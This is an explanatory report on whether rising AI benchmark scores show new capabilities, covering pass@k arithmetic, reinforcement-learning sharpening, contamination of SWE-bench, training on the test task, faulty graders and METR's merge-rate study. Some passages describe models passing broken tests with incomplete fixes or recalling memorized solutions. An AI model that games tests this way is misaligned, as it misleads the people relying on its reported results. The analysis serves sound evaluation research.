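# Whether generative AI can improve on benchmarks without gaining new capabilities

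## The claim and what would count as a new capability

Generative AI is software that produces text, program code, images or video on request. Most of the argument about its progress concerns large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one) and write by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers announce each new model with test scores, which are usually higher than the previous model's. Some observers think the models keep getting better at what they could already do but seldom or never become able to do anything else. Others point to programs, mathematical results and video clips that models from a few years ago could not have produced. The two groups dispute some facts, but they also mean different things by "could not", and readers have to choose one of these meanings before they can judge a new score.

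### How developers build and test models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A small, early example is HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), along with Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained to write programs. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many published puzzles. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and it writes the rest. A computer runs the result against an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and the attempt counts as correct only if it passes them all.

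Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt per problem, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, scored 0%. The 28.8% is an average of success rates across 164 problems. It would be about the same if Codex solved 47 of the problems every time and the rest never, or if it solved each problem a little more than a quarter of the time. The actual results fell between these extremes. A single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9 when the task was to add one to every number in a list, and 0.17 when it was to sum the odd numbers in even positions. The probability was only 0.005 for a function that unscrambles text whose characters another function has rotated in groups of three. The dispute is over whether a model that succeeds this rarely counts as able to do the task.

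Developers build a model in stages. The first and largest, pretraining, teaches it only to predict text. Everything after that is called post-training, and includes teaching the model to follow instructions and to solve problems. The base model is the one a given training stage starts from, usually a model fresh from pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after one kind of post-training. Its base models for mathematics had only been pretrained, while those for coding had already been trained to follow instructions.

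Yue and colleagues studied a training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, an automatic check compares its final answer with the known one (or runs its code against tests), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The check returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the goal of training is to maximize the average of these scores over the training problems. That average is the success rate, so RLVR directly optimizes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If every attempt at a problem fails, the check returns only zeros and the procedure has no success to reinforce. This is why some people suspect that RLVR can only strengthen what the base model already does occasionally.

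Developers use RLVR to make reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. An agent is a model that acts in an environment over several steps, such as searching the web or running code, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest form of the claim is that scores rise but nothing new ever becomes possible. The technology writer Ed Zitron has come closest to holding it. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* quotes him writing in the summer of 2024 that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing", apart from doing it faster and with some new inputs. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, collected similar later statements, including one from January 2026 that models were basically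 the same as a year earlier. Luu calls these statements false. He compares video clips from 2023 with clips from 2025, and he describes a new engine for searching text by pattern, with its own compiler, that now takes minutes of human time to build and would once, by his estimate, have cost a seven-figure sum. Luu writes as an opponent, but he allows that Zitron may have been speaking loosely, and he reports that Zitron conceded limited improvement in mid-2026.

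One clear exception would refute the claim that nothing new ever becomes possible. A defender would then have to argue that the exception was not really new. For example, they might say that the model could always, in some sense, write a pattern-matching engine and now just does so more reliably. That argument has some merit, as the arithmetic later in this report shows, but it changes the dispute from one about the models to one about the meaning of "new".

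A more moderate version of the claim holds that models do gain new abilities, but slowly, and only where developers train for them. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued for this view in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. He attributes the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pretraining larger models on more text. After GPT-4, he argues, the same recipe brought diminishing returns, so companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for specific types of task. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He considers the gains since then real but much narrower. His evidence that they were also less useful is thin. He quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the technology who had predicted disappointment for years, as saying that he did not hear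 many companies call 2025 models a lot more useful than those of 2024.

Newport's version of the claim makes a prediction about how a model's abilities are related. Scores on superficially unrelated benchmarks tend to rise together, so much so that a single number per model captures much of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so a developer who improves a model at all improves it across the board. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on many of them because customers want them. Newport's claim is fully compatible with the contingent world but not with the deep one. Since both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores, rising scores on many tests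 can't show which one we are in. A test on tasks that no developer had reason to train for would help.

The most cautious version of the claim is only that scores overstate real gains. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) argues that benchmarks isolate narrow skills from their real-world context, and that as the money at stake has grown, developers have trained more often on the benchmarks themselves or on synthetic data that closely resembles them. In its account, the resulting systems do well on tests but get worse in settings that differ only modestly. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) had already made a similar argument, that benchmarking has built-in limits that make higher scores an unreliable sign of greater general ability. By contrast, a *Nature* essay by Chen and co-authors (a different Chen from the lead author of the Codex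 paper) took the models' performance as evidence that artificial general intelligence, meaning broad and flexible competence of a human kind, has already arrived.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote to rebut that essay. They deny that test results establish general intelligence, but not that models have gained abilities, and they list correct solutions to some open problems in mathematics among the achievements that people misread. One could accept their whole argument and still think that models can do a great deal in 2026 that they could not do in 2023. The claim that scores overstate gains leaves open how large the overstatement is and whether any new capability remains after correcting for it.

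In *Are better models better?*, the analyst Benedict Evans writes that, leaving aside how meaningful benchmarks are, he cannot learn from them what he can do that he could not do before, or could not do as well. A score can measure how much better he can do something, but deciding whether he can do something new requires a line between can and cannot. The essay *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking such lines directly, as milestones, and putting sample outputs side by side instead of combining everything into one number. This is good advice when a milestone is a yes-or-no matter, but with a language model it often isn't, because the same model given the same task twice may fail once and succeed once.

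### Counting attempts

A language model normally chooses each token by a weighted random draw, so its attempts at a task differ. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers do not know p, and have to estimate pass@k from a sample. The obvious method is to generate k attempts and see whether any of them works. This gives a bare yes or no for each task and swings a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generated more attempts than they needed, n of them (200 in their case, for values of k up to 100), counted the number c that were correct, and computed

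pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts every possible set of k attempts that one could draw from the n. The numerator counts the sets that consist entirely of failures. The fraction is therefore the share of draws that would have missed, and subtracting it from one leaves the share that would have contained a success. Averaging over all the tasks gives the benchmark's figure, and one batch of n attempts serves for every k up to n.

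Suppose one attempt in 200 succeeded and we want pass@100. Exactly half of all the ways to draw 100 attempts from 200 include the successful one, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the measured success rate of 0.5% into the simpler formula above gives 39%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased downward. The curve of pass@k against p flattens as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The error hardly matters when successes are common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the estimator with 50 correct attempts out of 200 and puts pass@10 at about 0.94, which is the shortcut's answer; the full formula gives 0.948. The error matters more when successes are rare, and the dispute over new capabilities is about rare successes.

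The formula loses its advantage when k equals n, because it then returns 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did, just as the crude method does. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each of their curves, typically 128, 256 or 1,024. The points at the largest k, which bear most on what a model can do at all, are therefore also the noisiest for any single task.

They used those points to locate what may be called the capability boundary, the set of tasks a model can solve at least once within a stated budget of attempts. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on a task it can sometimes solve. Training can raise reliability without expanding the boundary, by making correct answers the model could already produce more likely. This is called sharpening. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had done little beyond sharpening the models they tested.

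A base model might solve a task once in 1,000 attempts on average, and training might then raise its success rate to one in two.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.6% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 4,096 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Whether training seems to add a new ability depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows per question. With one attempt, the model goes from almost no chance of solving the task to a 50% chance, and the evaluator will call this a new ability. With 4,096 attempts, the model solves the task both before and after training, and the evaluator will call the same training sharpening. With 1,024 attempts, the verdict depends partly on luck, because the untrained model solves the task at least once in 64% of runs, and two runs of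 the same experiment on it would disagree 46% of the time.

Both observers are correct, but they are asking different questions, and the right question depends on the purpose. Someone who pays for each attempt and has to read each answer cares about the top row, since an ability that appears once in 1,000 tries is of almost no use to them. A researcher who wants to know where the ability came from, and whether more of the same training will produce others, has reason to look at the rows below.

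Pass@k also depends on someone being able to pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct, self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the hidden tests were used to choose among them. Without the tests, submitting the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token solved 44.5%. A programmer with a good test suite can therefore get nearly the whole gain from repeated attempts, but a user who wants one piece of advice and can't check it gets rather little. Yue and colleagues state explicitly that they use pass@k to investigate the boundary, not to assess practical use.

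### Eliciting what a model can already do

The figures in the previous paragraphs all depend on how the testers ran the model. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, tools, more attempts or light training. Even the temperature setting, which controls how far random sampling strays from the most likely tokens, can matter. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had one attempt and 0.8 when it had 100. A higher temperature helps with 100 attempts because it produces varied answers instead of repeating the model's best guess.

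Prompts also affect how capable a model appears. Testers commonly give a base model a few worked examples, since a model trained only to continue text may not otherwise answer in the right format. Yue and colleagues left the examples out so that base and trained models would face the same conditions. They report that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses as a result, though enough attempts still produced correct ones. A tester who looked only at the first response would have concluded that the base models couldn't solve the problems. Judging whether a new model has gained a capability therefore requires comparing it with the best performance testers can elicit from the old one, which published score tables seldom include.

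Elicitation does not explain every benchmark gain. On HumanEval, GPT models of a size comparable to Codex scored near 0% with either one attempt or 100, whereas Codex scored 28.8% with one and 70.2% with 100. Sharpening within a budget of 100 attempts cannot account for that change, so within that budget the ability to solve these problems was new. The developers had trained for this ability, using 159 gigabytes of Python, which is consistent with Newport's version of the claim. But Chen and colleagues report that they were encouraged to build Codex by discovering that GPT-3 could write simple programs from descriptions, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. GPT-3 therefore had some of the skill that HumanEval was built to measure, even though it scored 0% on the benchmark.

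### Unlimited attempts and repeated failure

Allowing unlimited attempts would stop the verdict from changing with the budget, but even an untrained model would then count as having every capability, so training could never add one. At each position, a language model gives some probability, however small, to almost every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, so it is also positive. With enough attempts, any model will therefore write any text, including the correct answer to every problem that has one. Yue and colleagues note that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct line of reasoning. Producing a particular 100-token answer this way, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would take on the order of 10^500 attempts.

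Some samplers give certain texts a probability of exactly zero. Both Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues drew each token only from the most likely candidates that together make up 95% of the probability. But what the model can produce then depends on a software setting, and hardly anyone would call that the limit of its abilities. The sensible course is to choose a finite number of attempts, state it and justify it. Yue and colleagues allow up to 1,024 attempts, which they argue is well within practical means.

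A second problem with allowing many attempts is that a model can guess correctly in mathematics, where only the final answer is checked. Every answer on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students that Yue and colleagues used as a benchmark, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average. It would have the same success rates as the untrained model in the table above, including a 64% chance of getting any given problem right within 1,024 attempts. For this reason, Yue and colleagues read the written working behind a subset of the correct answers. Guessing is less of a problem for code, because passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

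The opposite mistake is to read too much into failure. Suppose a base model fails a task 64 times in 64 attempts and a trained version then solves it. This doesn't show that training created the ability from nothing, because a model with a true success rate of 4.6% would also fail all 64 attempts in about one such experiment in 20 (0.954^64 is roughly 0.05). At 95% confidence, 64 failures therefore rule out only success rates above 4.6%. A rate of 4% is not negligible, since it would produce about 41 correct answers in 1,024 attempts. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes about 2,995 failures in a row, lowering it to one in a million takes about three million, and no finite number lowers it to zero.

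The problem gets worse when researchers select tasks because the base model failed them. Imagine 100 tasks, each with a true success rate of 1%. After 64 attempts at each, about 53 tasks will have no successes, and a researcher might conclude that these are beyond the base model. But if the same model made another 64 attempts at each without any training, it would solve about 25 of the 53 at least once. Researchers who train the model between the two rounds and count newly solved tasks therefore need to subtract those 25 before crediting the training. In principle, they can easily correct for this by testing the base model again on the selected tasks, with the same budget that the trained model gets.

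It is still possible to get evidence of a new capability. The case would be strong if a base model, under good elicitation, failed several thousand times on a task whose answer nobody could guess, and the trained model then succeeded on most attempts. The success rate would have risen at least several hundredfold. Someone could still insist that the base model had the ability all along, with a success rate of one in 100,000, but that would make no difference to what anyone could do with the model.

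### Reliability over many steps

Many of the tasks people want agents to do require a long series of steps that must all succeed. In these tasks, doing old things better is harder to distinguish from doing new things than it is in single problems. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Solving p^n = 0.5 for n gives the length of task that the model completes half the time.

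| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 2 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 22 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 223 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | about 2,231 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate multiplies the feasible task length by about ten. On a benchmark of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would look like a small gain on a nearly solved test. On a task of 500 steps, the same change raises the success rate from 0.7% to 61%. A person who tried that task with both models would reasonably say that only the new one could do it, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

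The formula also shows why a respectable-sounding success rate may be of little use. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, calls a 50% success rate on a six-hour task essentially useless, because the chance of overall success drops sharply when someone chains three such tasks together. The chance of completing all three is 12.5% at a 50% success rate per task and 51% at 80%. A model that improves from 50% to 80% on tasks it could already sometimes do is therefore about four times as likely to complete the full 18 hours of work correctly.

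Real tasks can be easier or harder than the formula predicts. It assumes that one bad step ruins everything, which is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its mistakes. If a model succeeds at 99% of steps, notices 90% of its failures, and gets one more try at each of those, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.89%, and the task length it completes half the time grows from 69 steps to about 636. In this example, checking its own work helps the model almost as much as a tenfold cut in errors. Unlike a model that answers in one go, an agent that sees the results of its actions has a chance to do this checking.

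Assuming that all steps are equally hard is too optimistic. Chen and colleagues found that Codex had difficulty with descriptions of long chains of operations. Compounding errors could explain this, but so could an inability to perform some of the combinations at all. Greater reliability would let a model complete any long task made up of steps it can already perform, which may include a good deal of paid work. It would not help with a task that contains even one step the model cannot perform. A model that always fails one step out of 500 never completes the task, even if it always gets the other 499 right.

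## Checking whether the test itself explains a higher score

A higher score may reflect something about the test rather than the model. The developer may have trained the model on the questions themselves, or on many similar ones. The program that marks the answers may be faulty, or it may accept work that nobody would use. It makes sense to check for these problems in that order, because even with flawless marking, we learn little from the score of a model that has already seen the answers.

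### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It usually happens by accident, because developers gather training text from the public web, where many benchmarks are posted. One well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers have used since 2024 to compare agents. Each problem comes from a real issue report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the project's code as it stood at the time, and writes a change to the code. It is not given the tests used to grade that change. But the projects are public, including the fixes that human programmers wrote for the same problems.

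OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem over 15 turns. GPT-5 changed its approach as it went, and another model judged how much each reply revealed. Each of the three tested models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem in some cases. Given only one problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the corrected pattern for checking usernames, with the right line numbers.

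This proves exposure, but not how many points it added to the score, and OpenAI does not say how many problems were contaminated. Its best evidence of an effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's later history. If memory explained all 31 successes, it would account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, and it may have helped on other problems too.

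A developer can miss contamination because the training error falls and the benchmark score rises just as they would if the model were really learning. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that detecting it therefore takes evidence from outside the training process. One way to get this evidence is to search the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and items with the same meaning. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), the makers of Tulu 3 leave out any training dataset that overlaps with more than 2% of their test suite. Outsiders can seldom run such searches, because most developers keep their training data private.

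Researchers can write new questions to check whether a model scored well because it had already seen the old ones. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the fixed, public physics questions correctly, but only 26% of newly generated ones. The drop measures this contamination only if the new questions were no harder. GPT-4 is also an old model. Fodor doubts that new questions solve the problem, since a model can learn the form and structure of a test as well as its contents.

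### Practice on the test's format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied models that may never have seen a benchmark's questions but have practised on similar ones. They call this training on the test task and consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. A search for leaked questions would not detect it. Some developers mix question-and-answer exercises into the pretraining text. Others, including the makers of Gemma and Llama 3, chose their pretraining mixture by checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which a small classifier ranks documents by how closely they resemble benchmark examples and the developer keeps the top tenth of the text.

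Since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could not see how much practice each model had received, they gave all of them more. They took 56 base models and tested them on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. They fitted each model's accuracy A to the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is the amount of pretraining computation, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computation. The researchers then trained every model further on the same material and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples.

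As a control, the study also compared two copies of each model, using only older models, with one copy given some practice on the task and the other left untouched.

| Lead in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal training for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
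| The same, after equal training for all | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The leads that remained after equal training were not statistically significant. The control shows that practice alone can produce a lead as large as the newer models had, and that the method can remove it. Memorized questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when each model's answer was the continuation it rated most probable. When the models instead had to choose from the same answers listed as options, as on MMLU, the newer ones led by about as much as they did on MMLU.

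Models could still have been improving, because the equation compares models that used equal computation. Accuracy still rose with computation after the extra training, so a newer model that had used much more would still have scored higher. The effect of the extra training is also debatable. On MMLU it may have taught little besides the format, but on GSM8K, 600,000 mathematics examples could well have taught the older models some mathematics. In that case, the newer models did have a skill that the older ones lacked, although a developer could add it easily.

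Practice also affects claims that an ability emerges suddenly, meaning that models below a certain size do no better than guessing while larger ones do well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these jumps gradually disappear as models train on the task, because smaller models begin to score above chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses this effect by training models on a task before the ability has appeared, to try to predict when later models will manage it without such training.

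*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. When the models were tested as released, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better roughly 76% of the time. Agreement rose to roughly 88% when every model had first trained for the benchmark in question. (The study reports these as average rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76.) A single number per model then explained 86% of the variation in scores. Because each model received separate training for every benchmark, this suggests that one underlying quality determines how well a model learns a task. The model may still be unable to do the task until someone trains it, so the result does not clearly favour the "deep" world, in which one ability governs everything. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable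 numbers that training sets), which is small by commercial standards.

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both studies, has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. His group proposes giving models equal preparation before the test as one way to fix benchmarks.

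Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to reasoning models. They first gave each model reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding answers that matched the majority of its own attempts. In published results, versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math that developers had trained further led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models went through both steps, the lead almost vanished. Models trained on half of a benchmark did about as well on the other half, so they had not merely adapted to particular questions.

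Wang and Heckel gave the base model a short course of the same kind of training whose effect they wanted to measure, so it is hard to say that the model had the ability all along. Their experiment does show that one solved problem and some questions given without answers were enough to match most of what longer training had achieved. The exception was a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it was trained on that stronger model's outputs. It kept its lead, so practice does not explain every gain.

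### Faulty tasks and graders

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix a faulty benchmark, the original SWE-bench. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of those 500 were still flawed.

OpenAI found more faults in February 2026. It audited the 138 problems, out of 500, that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that a model often failed. The 82 problems make up 16% of the 500, but the true share of faulty problems may be higher, since the audit left out the other 362.

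In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that the description doesn't specify. In one problem, the task is to make a programming tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for additional functionality that the description doesn't cover. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical routine, but the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

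Faults like these can hide real gains. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, scores would stop at about 84% however good models became. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which would leave little room for a better model to score higher. The same faults can also create false gains, because a model that remembers the original fix knows the name the tests require. A rise in the last few points before 100% would be better evidence of memory or lucky guessing than of programming skill.

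OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. In a separate review, engineers found 249 broken, or 34.1%, with five engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

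The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Broken tasks can explain at most 34 points of that 57-point gain, even if the early models failed all 249 of them and the latest passed them all. At least 23 points must have come from tasks that the engineers did not find broken. OpenAI also found that contamination was rarer than in SWE-bench Verified and that no model could recite a complete original fix.

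However, the final score includes passes that it shouldn't. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count or 105 by the engineers', and more if it failed any sound ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The agents put about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in this group, and the engineers put about 69 (9.4%). The other passes on broken tasks probably came where the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading, and the model guessed or remembered what the tests required. The reviewers may also have been too quick to call some tasks broken.

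Evaluators can correct for faulty tasks by repairing or removing them and then rescoring both old and new models on the corrected benchmark, as Epoch AI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Rescoring only the new model would make the comparison worse, because the corrections alone can raise a score.

### A scoring rule easier than the job

A sound test may still check less than the job requires. The maintainers of a software project read a proposed change, called a pull request (PR), before they merge it into the code. They may reject it because it is badly written or breaks something the tests do not cover. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measured how much difference this makes in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified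 problems. The maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written each change.

Because maintainers' judgments vary, METR also resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

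METR does not take this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise the change after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 problems and found only one where a valid change had failed. OpenAI's audit suggests that such errors are more common on hard problems. If so, the true acceptance rates are somewhat higher than METR's.

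Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 50 minutes when its work was graded by tests and 8 minutes when it was graded by maintainers. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. Accounts of the study often describe the difference as a fall, but it was not a decline over time. METR gives both figures in an appendix and warns that they are less stable than its usual estimates because the tasks vary too little in length. It considers the large gap between the two graders reliable, but not the trend across models.

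That trend has caused a dispute. In METR's fitted lines, acceptance rates rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the sample includes only models that were the best available at release. For one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The post left out each of METR's data points in turn, fitted a curve to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the missing point. A flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a rising line.

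The square roots of the three curves' squared errors are about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points. A difference of 1.4 points is very weak evidence when there are only five data points, one for each model. The method also puts a rising line at a disadvantage here, because four of the five models came out in 2025. Leaving out the earliest model means extending a line from four closely spaced points back to mid-2024, where a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. A flat line could easily have the smallest error even if acceptance rates were rising.

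METR's breakdown of the rejections also shows progress that accept-or-reject decisions alone do not. The acceptance rate barely changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer model passed them and failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality.

On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that METR's sample mixes flagship models with mid-sized ones and ends before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when many programmers noticed a jump. Entropic Thoughts concedes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for the later models, but replies that people had also reported jumps throughout 2025. Those earlier reports are a fair reason to distrust impressions, but they do not strengthen METR's data, which are compatible with either a plateau or a moderate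 rise during 2025 and do not cover the models of 2026.

### What benchmark design protects

Benchmark makers often keep their questions private or ask for open-ended answers in the hope that the benchmark will stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such effects in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score it seems to allow. Their index is

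S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

where s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. S is 1 when the five are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. It was 0.7 or more, which the study counts as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

Neither private questions nor open-ended answers made a measurable difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to rule out a useful benefit. Private questions can also prevent contamination without making a benchmark last longer, since a benchmark can saturate because models have mastered its tasks. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age, though the researchers could not fully separate this from the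 effect of age.

The finding about size is partly built into the formula. More questions mean a smaller standard error, so the same gap between models gives a lower index. To limit this effect, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error from the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the top five scores on a 500-question benchmark run from 81% down to 78%, the index is 0.94 with their method but 0.25 with the full 500. When the researchers recalculated the index using the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

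A saturated benchmark is nearly useless for judging a new model. A lead of one or two points may be noise, and a tie at the top does not mean that progress has stopped, because a model with a new ability may have no way to show it.

### What a clean score leaves open

Even a score that passes all these checks measures performance only on the tasks in the benchmark. Fodor points out that few benchmark makers offer evidence that high scores correlate with good performance on work that matters. He cites interviews with 19 analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks in their decisions. Most of them doubted that the scores were relevant to real tasks.

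Many benchmarks also mark only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by a shortcut scores the same as one reached by sound reasoning. Fodor's example is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Human experts had a much larger advantage over non-experts on the hardest questions than on the others, but models did about equally well on both. He infers that the models were probably solving the questions in a different way from people and may have relied on superficial patterns. It is reasonable to infer a different method, but the claim about superficial patterns needs more evidence, because an unfamiliar method can still be a good one. Researchers could check by testing the models on tasks where the suspected shortcut would fail.

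A higher total also doesn't show whether the new model solves new tasks or only solves old ones more reliably. Testers need many attempts at each task to find out. They also have to run both models with comparable surrounding software, called a harness, because changing the harness alone has greatly changed the same model's score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

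## Reading the trend from one model to the next

Several years of model releases provide more evidence than a comparison of two models on one benchmark. Michael Dickens draws on this longer record in *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), a post in his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore. He observes that people often expect AI to get better at programming and assisting with research, but not to learn strategic planning or physical work. He answers that most of the impressive abilities of current systems are in areas where AI was basically useless five years earlier. Anyone who forecasts improvement without new skills is therefore predicting a break with recent history and needs a reason for it.

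### Skills that arrived and skills that did not

Programming is his best example. He says models first wrote working code in 2021 and first programmed autonomously in 2025. The jump on HumanEval from earlier GPT models to Codex supports the first date. The second date depends on what counts as autonomous. In METR's study, which covered models up to late 2025, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

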